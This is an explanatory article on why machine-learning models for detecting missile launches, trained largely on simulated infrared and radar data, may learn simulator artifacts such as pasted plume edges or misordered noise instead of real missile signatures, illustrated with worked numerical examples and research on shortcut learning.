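# Missile-detection models that learn simulator artifacts instead of real missile signatures

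## Why launch-detection models are trained on simulations, and what can go wrong

A missile-warning system is a network of satellites, radars and computers that detects missile launches and alerts military commanders. Machine learning can automate part of the detection. Engineers give a program many labelled examples from which it learns what a launch looks like, instead of writing the rules themselves. No real examples of a nuclear missile attack exist, so engineers have to generate much of the training data with simulators. A model trained on this data may learn traces of the simulator instead of the pattern a real missile produces. Such a model can score almost perfectly in testing and still miss a real launch.

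### What the sensors record

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust plume during the few minutes its engines burn. Ground-based radars send out radio pulses and time the echoes from the missile once it rises above the horizon. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in half an hour at most, so the system has to quickly distinguish real launches from everything else.

A missile's signature is the measurable pattern it produces in a sensor. In infrared, the signature includes the plume's brightness, its spread of energy across wavelengths and its motion from one frame to the next. Everything else in view, such as clouds, sun glints, fires and terrain, is called clutter.

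The plume alone does not determine the recorded signal. Upadhyay, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis*, set out the chain from hot object to pixel, and their equations amount to

V = A Ω ∫ ε(λ) B(λ,T) τ_atm(λ) τ_opt(λ) R(λ) dλ

Here V is the detector's voltage, A its area and Ω the solid angle it covers. B is the radiation that an ideal emitter at temperature T gives off at wavelength λ, and ε is the fraction of it that the real object emits. The two τ terms are the fractions of the radiation that the atmosphere and the optics let through, and R is the detector's sensitivity. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb some infrared wavelengths far more than others, and real detectors add electronic noise and respond unevenly. A simulator needs a formula or an assumption for each of these terms, and each can make simulated data differ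 from real data.

### Why there are no real attacks to learn from

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, asked at a January 2025 debate what the training data set for nuclear war is, and answered, "Thankfully, we don't have one" (Breaking Defense, *ChatNC3*, 2025). The only nuclear weapons used in combat were dropped from propeller-driven aircraft in 1945.

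Sensors have recorded many missiles, though. SatNews (2024) reported that two new US tracking satellites captured a hypersonic test flight from Wallops Island, Virginia, in June 2024. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long, a nuclear strategist at MIT, argues that AI could speed up the assessment of a possible attack by combining live sensor data with data from earlier launches.

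Long and Scharre are largely talking about different data. A test usually involves one missile launched from a known range in peacetime, whereas an attack could involve many missiles at once, including types that no foreign sensor has ever observed in flight, launched from operational sites. Researchers can therefore learn a good deal from test recordings about how a single plume looks, but very little about how an attack looks.

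Official and scholarly sources support the narrower claim that relevant data are scarce. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, that military training data remain limited compared with commercial data. Space Systems Command, the US Space Force's acquisition arm, says in *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation*, an article marking a December 2025 award, that real data are "often limited, especially for next-generation or future threats".

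ASSET, the subject of that article, is a government-owned program that produces synthetic infrared imagery. The command lists training AI among its uses. Bryan Steward, chief scientist at the command's TAP Lab, said that even developers with access to classified data report using ASSET for up to 90 percent of their work. Industry also relies on simulation. In February 2024, the Space Development Agency hired the California company EpiSci to write AI software that detects hypersonic missiles, and EpiSci told SpaceNews it would demonstrate the software on simulated satellite video from the contractor Raytheon.

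Software built on simulated data can work on real data. According to Space Systems Command, developers used ASSET to build processing software for a wide-field infrared sensor before its launch in 2022, and the software needed "only minimal adjustments" once real data arrived, which saved more than six months. This is the best public evidence that software built on simulated missile-warning data can work on real data, but it comes from an agency describing its own prize-winning tool. The account includes no error rates and leaves unclear whether the software used learned models. DefenseScoop reported a similar claim by Slingshot Aerospace, a company in a neighbouring field, which said it trained a model on simulated satellite constellations and then found unusual satellites in real ones.

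### Training and testing on simulated scenes

The usual method is supervised classification. Developers run the simulator many times to produce attack scenes, which contain attacking missiles, and peacetime scenes, which do not. Each scene might be a short stack of infrared frames. No one has to label the scenes by hand, because each scene's script determines its correct label.

The model is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters, that turns a scene into a score between 0 and 1. During training, an algorithm compares the score with the label, computes a penalty for the error and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this many times across the whole data set. The model receives pixels and labels but nothing that marks which part of the scene matters, so it can learn any pattern that lowers the penalty.

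Before training starts, developers set aside a random share of the scenes, perhaps a fifth, as a test set. If the model scores well on these unseen scenes, it has done more than memorise the training examples. This standard check is useful, but it can miss cases where the model has learned something other than the intended pattern.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its common name. It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real-world use. For example, a network trained on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass may appear to recognise cows but fail on a cow on a beach, because it was relying on the grass.

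*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a later survey by Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024), defines the idea more precisely. It divides a task's input features into those relevant to solving the task as intended and all the rest. A correlation between an irrelevant feature and the correct answer is spurious, and a shortcut appears when a model bases its decision on such a correlation. The survey also distinguishes world-induced correlations, which exist in reality (cows tend to stand on grass), from sampling-induced correlations, which exist only in the data set because of how someone collected it, as when a photographer's signature appears on every picture of one class.

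World-induced and sampling-induced shortcuts both have counterparts in missile warning. If most known launches come from a few sites, a model might learn the sites and overlook a mobile launcher elsewhere, which would be a world-induced shortcut. A simulator artifact is a regularity that comes from how the data were made, such as how the simulator draws a plume, adds noise or scripts a scenario, and that is absent or different in real recordings. Simulator artifacts are an extreme case of the sampling-induced kind, because the simulator generates every pixel of the scene.

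The documented cases come mostly from photographs, text and medical images. In the survey by Steinmann and colleagues, the case closest to a sensor problem comes from sheet-metal manufacturing, where models that predicted product quality from sensor data relied on production speed instead of the forces applied to the metal. These cases show that models can rely on the wrong features in very different kinds of data, but not how often this would happen in missile warning.

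### Two causes of the reality gap

Engineers call the drop in a model's performance when it moves from simulated to real data the reality gap. It has two causes that produce similar symptoms but need different fixes.

One problem is missing variation. Suppose a model has learned what a plume looks like, but the simulator never placed thin, high cloud between the plume and the satellite. A real launch under this kind of cloud appears dimmer than anything in the training data, and the model misses it. The model used the right feature but was trained on too narrow a range of examples. Adding cloud to the simulator should help.

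The other cause is reliance on an artifact. Suppose the simulator draws each plume separately and pastes it into a background image, leaving a faint, unnaturally sharp edge. A model that has learned to rely on the edge will miss a real plume, even in clear sky and at a brightness that appeared thousands of times in training, because real plumes have no such edge. Adding cloudier scenes will not help if the simulator pastes in those plumes the same way. More simulated data will not help either, because the simulator leaves the same artifacts in every scene. Geirhos and colleagues point out that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a data set grows by orders of magnitude.

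Testing a model on easy real launches, those well inside the range of simulated conditions, can help distinguish missing variation in the training data from dependence on a simulator artifact. A model affected only by missing variation should detect these launches, while one that depends on an artifact may miss them. The size of the reality gap alone does not distinguish the two causes, and both can affect the same model.

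### Why a test set from the same simulator cannot reveal an artifact

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes around, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fitted the original data (shape, number of white pixels and location), and testing on more images from the same source could not show which one the network had learned.

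The same argument applies to simulated launches because it does not depend on the type of image. Let s equal 1 when a scene contains a missile signature and a equal 1 when it contains the artifact. If the simulator leaves the artifact in every attack scene and in no peacetime scene, then s = a throughout the training and test sets. The rules "flag if s" and "flag if a" then give the same answer on every scene, so a larger test set cannot help tell them apart. They give different answers only on a real launch, where s = 1 and a = 0.

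In practice, the artifact may not match simulated attacks perfectly. If it appears in 99 percent of simulated attack scenes, a model that relies only on the artifact still catches 99 percent of them, and developers would probably mistake the missed one percent for ordinary error.

This problem has occurred in medicine. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly poorly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. This could be detected only by testing the classifier on scans from other hospitals.

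### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUC

Developers choose a threshold, and a scene that scores above it triggers an alert. The detection rate is the share of attack scenes that score above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of peacetime scenes that do. AUC ("area under the curve") does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random attack scene scores higher than a random peacetime scene, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

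The invented scores below show how the measures behave when a model depends on an artifact.

| Scenes | Scores |
|---|---|
| Four simulated attack scenes | 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.40 |
| Five peacetime scenes | 0.60, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Four real attack scenes, without the artifact | 0.45, 0.25, 0.15, 0.08 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags three of the four simulated attacks (a 75 percent detection rate) and one of the five peacetime scenes (a 20 percent false-alarm rate). The attack scores higher in 19 of the 20 possible pairs of one simulated attack and one peacetime scene, so the AUC is 0.95.

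When real attacks replace the simulated ones, the detection rate drops to zero. The attack scene now scores higher than the peacetime scene in 10 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance. The false-alarm rate is still 20 percent because the peacetime scenes have not changed, so an operator who saw only peacetime data would not notice the failure.

A warning system also needs a far lower false-alarm rate than this toy model has. A sensor that records a scene every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would mean about nine false alarms daily.

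### What is publicly known about fielded systems

No fielded missile-warning model is publicly known to have failed because it learned simulator artifacts. The best-known false alarm long predates today's learned models. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite signaled that five American missiles were attacking, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, according to bidt, a Bavarian research institute. The OECD's incident monitor does list the EpiSci project, but the entry, *AI Software Developed to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space* (2024), records a possible future hazard and no harm.

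One reason for the clean record may be that such models are not yet used for launch detection. Early-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify launches and trajectories and pass the result to human operators for validation, according to a 2024 background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Developers write the rules in a rule-based system, so it cannot learn a shortcut through training, although people who tune the rules on simulated data can still build in errors from the simulation. Mishra and Reiner repeated the description a year later, but they cite the SIPRI paper for it, so theirs is not independent confirmation. SIPRI also warns that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can learn about plans and practice.

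Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI that merges data from several sensors to enter strategic warning, partly to reduce false positives. They infer this from official priorities and hints, and do not name any deployed model.

Long considers the risk of an AI false alarm "likely modest" compared with that of the existing semi-automated process. He may well be right, but his judgement does not address the risk of missing a real attack. At the 2025 debate, Scharre worried that a system could perform accurately in peacetime and then fail in a crisis, after people had come to trust it because of its good record. Years without an alarm would not settle the disagreement, since a model that had learned the real missile signature and one that had learned a simulator artifact could both raise no alarm on days without a launch.

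## Why training favours an artifact over the signature

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the label, so a model learns to use an artifact only if it varies with the label. If a simulator adds the same unrealistically smooth noise to every scene, the noise doesn't help the model classify scenes. But if the simulator smooths only the area around each plume, smoothness predicts an attack and the model learns to use it. In the extreme case, where developers combine simulated attacks with real peacetime recordings, any trace of the simulator predicts an attack.

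### A worked example with two features

As an invented example, suppose a detector measures the strength of the missile signature, s, and the strength of a simulator artifact, a, in each scene. The training set contains equal numbers of peacetime and simulated attack scenes. Within each class, s and a vary independently and are normally distributed with a variance of 1. Both average 0 in peacetime scenes. In simulated attacks, s averages 2 and a averages 4, so the artifact separates the classes twice as widely as the signature does.

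If a feature averages 0 in peacetime and d in an attack, then a measured value x changes the logarithm of the odds of an attack by dx − d²/2. For independent features these terms add up:

(2s − 2) + (4a − 8) = 2s + 4a − 10

The best detector for the simulated data therefore computes 2s + 4a and raises an alarm when the result is above 10. An artifact with the same average in both classes would have d = 0, so its term would vanish.

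The score averages 0 in peacetime and 2×2 + 4×4 = 20 in simulated attacks. Its variance is 2² + 4² = 20, so its standard deviation is about 4.47. The threshold is 10/4.47 = 2.24 standard deviations from each average, so the detector catches 98.7 percent of simulated attacks and raises false alarms in 1.3 percent of peacetime scenes.

A real attack has the signature but lacks the artifact, so its score averages 4, which is 1.34 standard deviations below the threshold. About 9 percent of real attacks set off the alarm. A peacetime scene that carries the artifact, perhaps because an image-processing step left a similar trace, scores 16 on average and sets off a false alarm about 91 percent of the time.

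| Share of scenes that raise an alarm | Both features (threshold 10) | Signature alone (threshold 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attacks | 98.7% | 84% |
| Real attacks, without the artifact | 9% | 84% |
| Peacetime scenes | 1.3% | 16% |
| Peacetime scenes that carry the artifact | 91% | 16% |

The 84 percent detection rate somewhat overstates how good the signature detector is, because it comes with a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Raising the threshold to 2.24 cuts false alarms to 1.3 percent and detections to 41 percent, which is still more than four times the two-feature detector's rate on real attacks. But the signature detector scores worse by every measure on a simulated test set, so a developer who picks the model with the best test score would choose the two-feature detector, even though it detects fewer real attacks.

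The two-feature detector retains some ability to recognise real attacks. Its AUC falls from 0.999 in simulation to 0.74 on real attacks, compared with 0.92 for the signature alone. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed attacks but cause more false alarms. Without real attack data, however, a developer would not know that the threshold needed lowering.

### Inference under the simulator's model

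The two-feature detector makes no mistake about the simulated world, where the artifact really is the best evidence of an attack. Le, Baydin and colleagues (2017), in *Using Synthetic Data to Train Neural Networks is Model-Based Reasoning*, showed that this holds for neural networks trained on synthetic data in general. They worked with Captchas, the images of distorted text that websites use to keep out automated programs. Their generator first picked hidden causes x, such as the letters, their spacing and the distortion, and then drew an image y. The network received the image and had to recover the causes. The standard training penalty turned out to equal, apart from a constant, the average over simulated images of

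D_KL( p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y) )

Here p(x|y) is the probability of the causes x given the image y under the generator's rules, and q(x|y) is the probability the network assigns. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second distribution is from the first and is zero only when they match. Training therefore pushes the network towards the answers that would be correct if the world behaved exactly as the simulator does.

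In missile warning, x is whether an attack is under way and y is the sensor data. If the simulator is wrong, even a perfectly trained model learns the wrong probability of an attack. A typical real attack in the worked example has s = 2 and a = 0, so its log-odds are 4 − 10 = −6. A perfectly trained model would give it a 0.25 percent chance of being an attack. More training would not raise this estimate, because nearly every simulated scene with those values was from peacetime.

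The average also covers only scenes that the simulator generates. A real scene unlike any of them has almost no influence on training, so the network has to extrapolate to it. Researchers who use simulators to estimate quantities in biology and physics call this misspecification. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* (2025) defines a simulator as misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data. The network's answers may then be inaccurate even if training has converged. They can also be overconfident, according to *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025).

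Even when the model is wrong, conventional Bayesian methods, which calculate how probable the data are under each setting of the model, tend to settle on the setting closest to the truth with enough computation. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) describes this estimate as wrong but interpretable. A network trained on bad simulations can't be relied on to produce it.

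The Captcha experiments show how large the effect can be. Le and colleagues trained networks on seven styles of synthetic Captcha, and the networks correctly read between 91.0 and 99.9 percent of new images from the same generators. The researchers then collected and labelled 500 real Captchas each from Wikipedia and Facebook, and the networks' success rate on these was practically zero.

Small changes to the synthetic images did similar damage. Noise that people could barely see cut the success rate on Wikipedia-style images from 93.6 to 24.0 percent, and changing the letter spacing by one pixel cut it to 65.2 percent. None of the training images had this noise, whatever letters they showed, so the network could not have used its absence as a cue. An artifact shared by every scene can therefore still do harm, because the network may depend on conditions that real scenes do not meet.

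Le and colleagues raised the success rate to 81 percent on Wikipedia's images and 42 percent on Facebook's by adding random elastic distortions to the generator, more varied than those in real Captchas. They concluded that a simulator that covers too much is preferable to one that is subtly wrong. However, *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, warns that wide parameter ranges require many more simulations or make the results less accurate.

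These results are for networks that read letters, and the researchers did not trace the failure on real images to any particular artifact. The results support the claim that a network can fit its simulator too closely to work outside it. Adding variety to the simulator would weaken a missile-warning model's shortcut only if it also broke the link between the artifact and the label.

### Why the easier cue comes first

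In the worked example, the artifact gets more weight because it is the better predictor. A network may also favour a weaker predictor because it is easier to learn. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that networks classifying textured images relied on a few coarse patterns, although the many fine patterns in the same images predicted the label better. An infrared plume that changes shape, brightness and position from frame to frame is probably harder to learn than a sharp edge or a fixed noise level.

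Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the neural tangent kernel to explain the preference. When a training step adjusts the model's parameters to correct the output for one scene, the outputs for other scenes change as well. For any two scenes, the kernel measures how much a small correction to the output for one changes the output for the other. Formally, it is the inner product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters.

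An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs across the whole data set that training fits independently of other patterns, and its eigenvalue λ sets how fast. In a very wide network the kernel barely changes during training. With a squared-error penalty, the share of the initial error left along a pattern after time t is then

e^(−ηλt)

where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is six times another's, the faster pattern has lost 99 percent of its error when the slower one has lost only 54 percent.

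Lim and colleagues proved that in linear networks, the simplest kind, the patterns that match the largest clusters of training examples have the largest eigenvalues. If most examples cluster by a shortcut feature, such as the background of a photograph, the network learns the shortcut first. The shortcut also keeps more influence on the output after training if examples within each cluster vary enough.

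In the worked example, with both features shifted to average zero overall, the formula gives the pattern s + 2a an eigenvalue of 6 and the pattern 2s − a an eigenvalue of 1. The fast pattern, s + 2a, is the flawed detector 2s + 4a scaled by half. Isolating the signature requires combining both patterns, but 2s − a has the same average in attack and peacetime scenes, so the model has no reason to use it when fitting the labels.

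The researchers then tested whether the theory extends to more realistic networks, using handwritten digits with a colour or patch as the cue and photographs of birds, faces, dogs and cats. In the bird data, 95 percent of waterbirds appeared against water and 95 percent of landbirds against land. A ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, recognised waterbirds 93 percent of the time on water but 47 percent on land. It also mistook 24 percent of landbirds on water for waterbirds, compared with under 1 percent on land.

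To connect this behaviour to the kernel, Lim and colleagues measured "availability", or how closely a set of image labels lines up with the top eigenfunctions. Labels based on the shortcut were more available than the true labels. Enlarging the patch on the digit images from one pixel to a seven-by-seven square raised the shortcut's availability further.

The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence that shortcuts occur. For the bird photographs, the average gap in availability under the usual training penalty was 0.015, with a spread of 0.045 across five runs. The shortcut labels also came from inspecting the networks' predictions, so it is no surprise that the predictions matched those labels slightly better than the true ones. The proofs cover linear networks and simple clusters, and the measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one is present. None of the experiments used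 infrared or radar data.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove, in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, that a small non-linear network trained with SGD learns a spurious cue before the true signal. The cue is a single input, while the signal requires the network to compare two inputs, neither of which is informative alone. The network learns the cue exponentially fast. Once it classifies most examples correctly and with confidence, the penalty on them nearly disappears. Little error then remains to drive learning of the signal, so that learning stalls.

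Whether the network learns the signal depends on how often the cue is wrong. If these counterexamples become rare enough as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them falls towards zero, even when there is enough data to have learned the signal without the cue. In one simulated run with 100 inputs, the signal remained suppressed even though the cue was wrong in 10 percent of examples. When counterexamples were more frequent, the network eventually learned the signal but also kept the cue. There are no counterexamples when an artifact appears in every simulated attack and no peacetime scene.

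### Whether more data helps

More data can dislodge a shortcut that makes mistakes. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × D

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples and D is the number of extra bits per example that the rule's errors cost. A simple, imperfect rule wins on a small data set because L dominates. As N grows, a more complicated but more accurate rule becomes worth its cost.

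Suppose the signature takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the artifact, but relying on the artifact uses an extra 0.1 bits per scene. The signature then gives the shorter total description once there are more than 20,000 scenes. If the artifact uses only 0.001 extra bits per scene, that takes more than 2 million scenes. If the artifact predicts every label perfectly, no number of scenes is enough. In the worked example, too, adding simulated scenes only brings the fitted detector closer to 2s + 4a.

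More training data can make a network switch from the real signal to an artifact. Marty and colleagues trained networks on digit images with watermarks that predicted the label better than the digit's shape but were harder to learn, because the network had to memorise many patterns. With a moderate amount of data the networks relied on the digits, and with more data they switched to the watermarks. Across the experiments, the switching points predicted by the researchers' theory had a correlation of 0.976 with those observed. The theory assumes that a network uses one feature or another, but the real networks shifted gradually, and real tasks offer many partly useful features. A larger simulated data set might likewise lead a missile-warning model to learn a complicated artifact that it would not have learned from a smaller one.

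### Whether larger models or regularisation help

The evidence on how network size affects shortcut learning is mixed. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined an image of a 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or truck. Either half was enough to determine the label. The networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit, and this did not change with larger networks, regularisation, training on deliberately altered images or combining several networks. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes other experiments in which deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias.

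In the 2026 work, the trained networks did respond to the car or truck when only their highest-ranked components were kept. If that result holds more widely, a model that relies on an artifact may still contain a usable representation of the signature. Developers would need data without the artifact to check for that representation and to make the model use it.

Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights or outputs, usually to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data, but a simulator artifact is a systematic pattern. In the worked example, the common "ridge" penalty on squared weights shrinks both weights in the same proportion, so every decision stays the same once the threshold is adjusted to match.

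Regularisation can also increase a model's reliance on an artifact. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved for linear regression that the ridge penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on simulated test scenes would be working in that range. Lim and colleagues found that a shortcut could still dominate a linear network's decisions under a method designed to counter shortcuts by penalising large outputs.

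Giving the model information from outside the biased data set has had more success. Lim and colleagues trained networks to distinguish dogs from cats when 95 percent of the cats and 5 percent of the dogs were dark. A network trained from scratch classified mainly by colour, while one first trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection that includes both animals, classified mainly by species. Training on ImageNet first does not always work, since the ResNet-18 that failed on waterbirds had also done so. A missile-warning model could similarly train first on recordings of real rocket launches, so that plume features are already easy for it to use when it begins training on simulated attacks.

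Developers can also direct a network to the relevant part of its input by giving it a rough answer computed from that part alone, as Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022) did in *Fighting Fire with Fire*. In a driving simulator, networks trained to imitate an expert had learned to repeat their previous action, so cars that stopped at a red light often never started again. Supplying a rough answer based on the latest video frame raised the share of completed routes from 34 to 49 percent. On photographs of animals, including some in unfamiliar settings, a rough answer based on the foreground raised accuracy from 42.6 to 49.0 percent, while two standard ways of altering the training images gave 41.5 and 43.8 percent.

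The method works only if the designer knows where the real evidence is and if the shortcut is somewhere else. Directing a missile-warning model to the plume would reduce its reliance on artifacts in the background. But if the artifact is in how the simulator draws the plume, the method would direct the model to the artifact.

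## Traces left by rendering and idealised noise

A simulator builds an infrared image in roughly the order the radiation travels, from the plume through the atmosphere and optics to the detector, and programmers simplify every step. A simplification can become a cue if, for instance, the simulator applies a step to clouds and fires but not to the missile.

### From the plume to the pixel

A real plume is a turbulent jet of hot gas that flickers, and it spreads out as the missile climbs into thinner air. Calculating this flow for every scene takes a lot of computing time, so a simulator may keep a small library of plume textures and rotate or rescale them. If 100,000 simulated attacks share 50 textures, each appears about 2,000 times, and a model can learn to recognise those textures without learning what plumes have in common. Repeated backgrounds carry a similar risk (see "Habits in how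 scenarios are scripted").

The simulator then combines the plume with the background. In reality, the plume's radiation adds to the background radiation that passes through the gas, and the lens blurs both together. Pasting a finished plume onto a finished background skips this shared blur, so pasted plumes have unnaturally sharp edges.

How much the atmosphere dims the plume depends on the wavelength, the length and angle of the path, the humidity and the cloud. LOWTRAN, one of the simpler standard programs for calculating this dimming, assumes that the air is the same everywhere at a given height, as Upadhyay and colleagues note in their survey. Some developers may simplify further and calculate the dimming once, for a standard atmosphere. Within each wavelength band, every simulated plume then loses the same share of its radiation, so the ratio between two bands hardly varies, whereas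 it would vary widely across real launches.

A lens spreads the light from a single point over several pixels, in a pattern called the point spread function. Simulators often use one symmetrical pattern for the whole image, while a real telescope's pattern changes towards the edge of the view and with temperature and vibration. The difference matters most for distant missiles, which are too far away to show any shape of their own and look like the point spread function itself. These simulators therefore give every distant missile the same shape.

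The simplest models of a detector assume that voltage rises in proportion to the radiation received, but Upadhyay and colleagues point out that real detectors often respond nonlinearly. Real detectors also have dead pixels, pixels that flicker, stripes where a whole column shares a faulty amplifier, and faint afterimages of bright objects. A simulator may replace all of this with independent Gaussian noise, a random number added to each pixel regardless of its brightness, its neighbours or the previous frame. A missile-detection model trained on such images might mistake a flickering pixel for a target, because its training data contained none. If the peacetime scenes are real recordings and the attacks are simulated, the model can also learn to treat dead pixels as evidence that there is no attack.

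The last step turns voltages into whole numbers. Thermal cameras typically measure brightness in 14 bits, or 16,384 levels, and compress it to 256, according to *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026). Automatic gain control stretches the contrast to suit each scene, which leaves gaps in the histogram, the count of pixels at each level. A simulator that writes out 256 levels directly produces a smooth histogram. With gain control, one very bright object can also darken the rest of the picture, but a plume pasted in afterwards does not. Missile-warning satellites may process their data differently from a commercial camera, but any digital sensor does some conversion of this kind.

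Radar simulators also produce artifacts that a detection model can learn. A programmer may model a missile as a few fixed reflecting points, which makes its echo fluctuate too regularly as the missile turns. Simulated clutter, the unwanted echoes from terrain or waves, often varies independently from pulse to pulse, whereas real clutter changes more slowly. The simulator may also add the missile's echo after modelling the receiver's noise and limits, or place the missile at the exact centre of a range cell, the smallest interval of distance that the radar can resolve.

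### A worked example of the order of noise

Adding the noise and the missile in the wrong order can create a cue even when each looks realistic by itself. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects an average of N electrons per frame fluctuates by about √N. If the background supplies 10,000 electrons per pixel, the fluctuation is about 100. A real plume that adds 5,000 electrons raises the average to 15,000 and the fluctuation to about 122.

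Now suppose the simulator adds the plume as a constant 5,000 electrons after it has added noise to the background. The average is again 15,000, but the fluctuation stays at 100 because adding a constant does not change the spread. Sun glints of the same brightness fluctuate correctly because the simulator draws them as part of the background, before it adds the noise.

| Bright patch | Average | Fluctuation |
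|---|---|---|
| Simulated sun glint, drawn before the noise | 15,000 | 122 |
| Simulated plume, pasted in after the noise | 15,000 | 100 |
| Real sun glint | 15,000 | 122 |
| Real plume | 15,000 | 122 |

The simulated plumes and glints are too similar in brightness to tell apart, but they differ in how much they fluctuate. A model trained on these scenes therefore learns to classify a bright, steady patch as a missile and a bright, noisy patch as a glint. Real plumes are bright and noisy, so the model classifies them as glints. It might also classify a glint as a missile if the glint is strong enough to saturate the detector, because the signal then barely fluctuates.

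The cue works better when the model can combine more measurements. With nine pixels from a single frame, a threshold on the measured fluctuation sorts about 65 percent of the patches correctly, which is not much better than guessing. With the same nine pixels over 45 frames, it sorts about 99.8 percent correctly, provided the brightness itself stays steady. Infrared warning data arrive as a sequence of frames, so a model could combine that many.

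The cue weakens when other noise dominates. If the electronics added 200 electrons of noise to every pixel, the real plume would fluctuate by about 235 electrons and the pasted one by about 224. The gap would shrink from 22 percent to 5 percent, and the model would need far more frames to exploit it.

Drawing the plumes before adding the noise fixes the problem. Pasting in the glints after the noise would also remove the cue, because the noise would then be equally wrong in both classes.

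### Evidence on pasted edges

The clearest measurements of how pasting affects a detector come from photographs of groceries. In *Cut, Paste and Learn*, Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert (2017) trained a detector to find particular products, such as one brand of rice, in kitchens. They cut the products out of real photographs, pasted them onto photographs of indoor scenes and tested the detector on real kitchen photographs not used in training. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more of the products with fewer false detections.

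| How the researchers joined product and background | Score on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Plain pasting | 65.9 |
| Blurred edges | 68.9 |
| Poisson blending, which evens out brightness across the edge | 58.4 |
| A mixture of methods across the training images | 72.4 |
| The same scene repeated with different methods | 73.7 |

In the last version, several copies of a scene differ only in how the product's edge looks. No single kind of edge consistently appears with the product, so the detector gains little by relying on one. This version raised the score by 7.8 points over plain pasting.

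Poisson blending gives smoother edges than plain pasting, yet it scored lowest. *DeePaste* (2021), which repeated the experiment's set-up, suggests that this is because the method often hides large parts of the object to blend it well. Smoother edges can therefore do harm if the blending damages what the detector is supposed to learn.

*A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* (2023) reports a similar pattern. Plain pasting did worst, three kinds of blurring did about equally well, and mixing all four, including plain pasting, did best. The detector also did better with 5,000 synthetic images than with more.

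Dwibedi and colleagues concluded that plain pasting leads the training algorithm to focus on the edges and neglect the object. Their scores support this but don't show which pixels the detector used. Some of the improvement in scores may also come from more varied images. There is more direct evidence that a driving network at NVIDIA used artifacts of image warping (see "Tests that change the simulated scene").

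Leaving partly hidden products out of the training images lowered the detector's score from 73.7 to 63.1, a larger loss than plain pasting caused. Missing variation contributed more to the reality gap here than pasting artifacts did.

A pasted plume would have the same kind of edge as a pasted bag of rice. Once that edge stops being useful, the detector can still learn the bag's printed label and recognisable shape, but a small plume has far fewer features to learn.

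### Backgrounds and lookalikes

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons and research laboratory, face a data shortage closer to the one in missile warning. Nuclear inspectors could use software that spots uranium containers in photographs, but there are few real images to train it on. In *But it Looks so Real!* (2022), Gastelum, Shead and Marshall trained models on computer-generated images of these containers and tested them on real photographs. For each comparison, they trained two sets of ten models and compared the averages, which reduces the effect of chance. They report the direction of each effect but no accuracy figures.

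In earlier experiments with robotic manipulator arms, the team rendered the arms in front of panoramic photographs of industrial sites, which also supplied the lighting. When they kept the same arms but replaced the panoramas with ordinary industrial photographs, accuracy on real images fell, and it fell further with plain colours and random textures. This surprised the researchers because they had chosen the backgrounds at random, so the backgrounds carried no information about whether an arm was present.

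Even a background that doesn't predict the label can affect how much a model has to learn. When the background is plain brown, the arm is the only object, so a model can get every training image right by detecting anything that isn't brown. Against a cluttered factory, it has to distinguish the arm from pipes and railings. The ordinary photographs may also have done harm through mismatched lighting. An arm lit by one factory and placed in front of another has the wrong highlights and shadows, which a model could use to detect the arm, as it could use a pasted edge. The team did not test either explanation.

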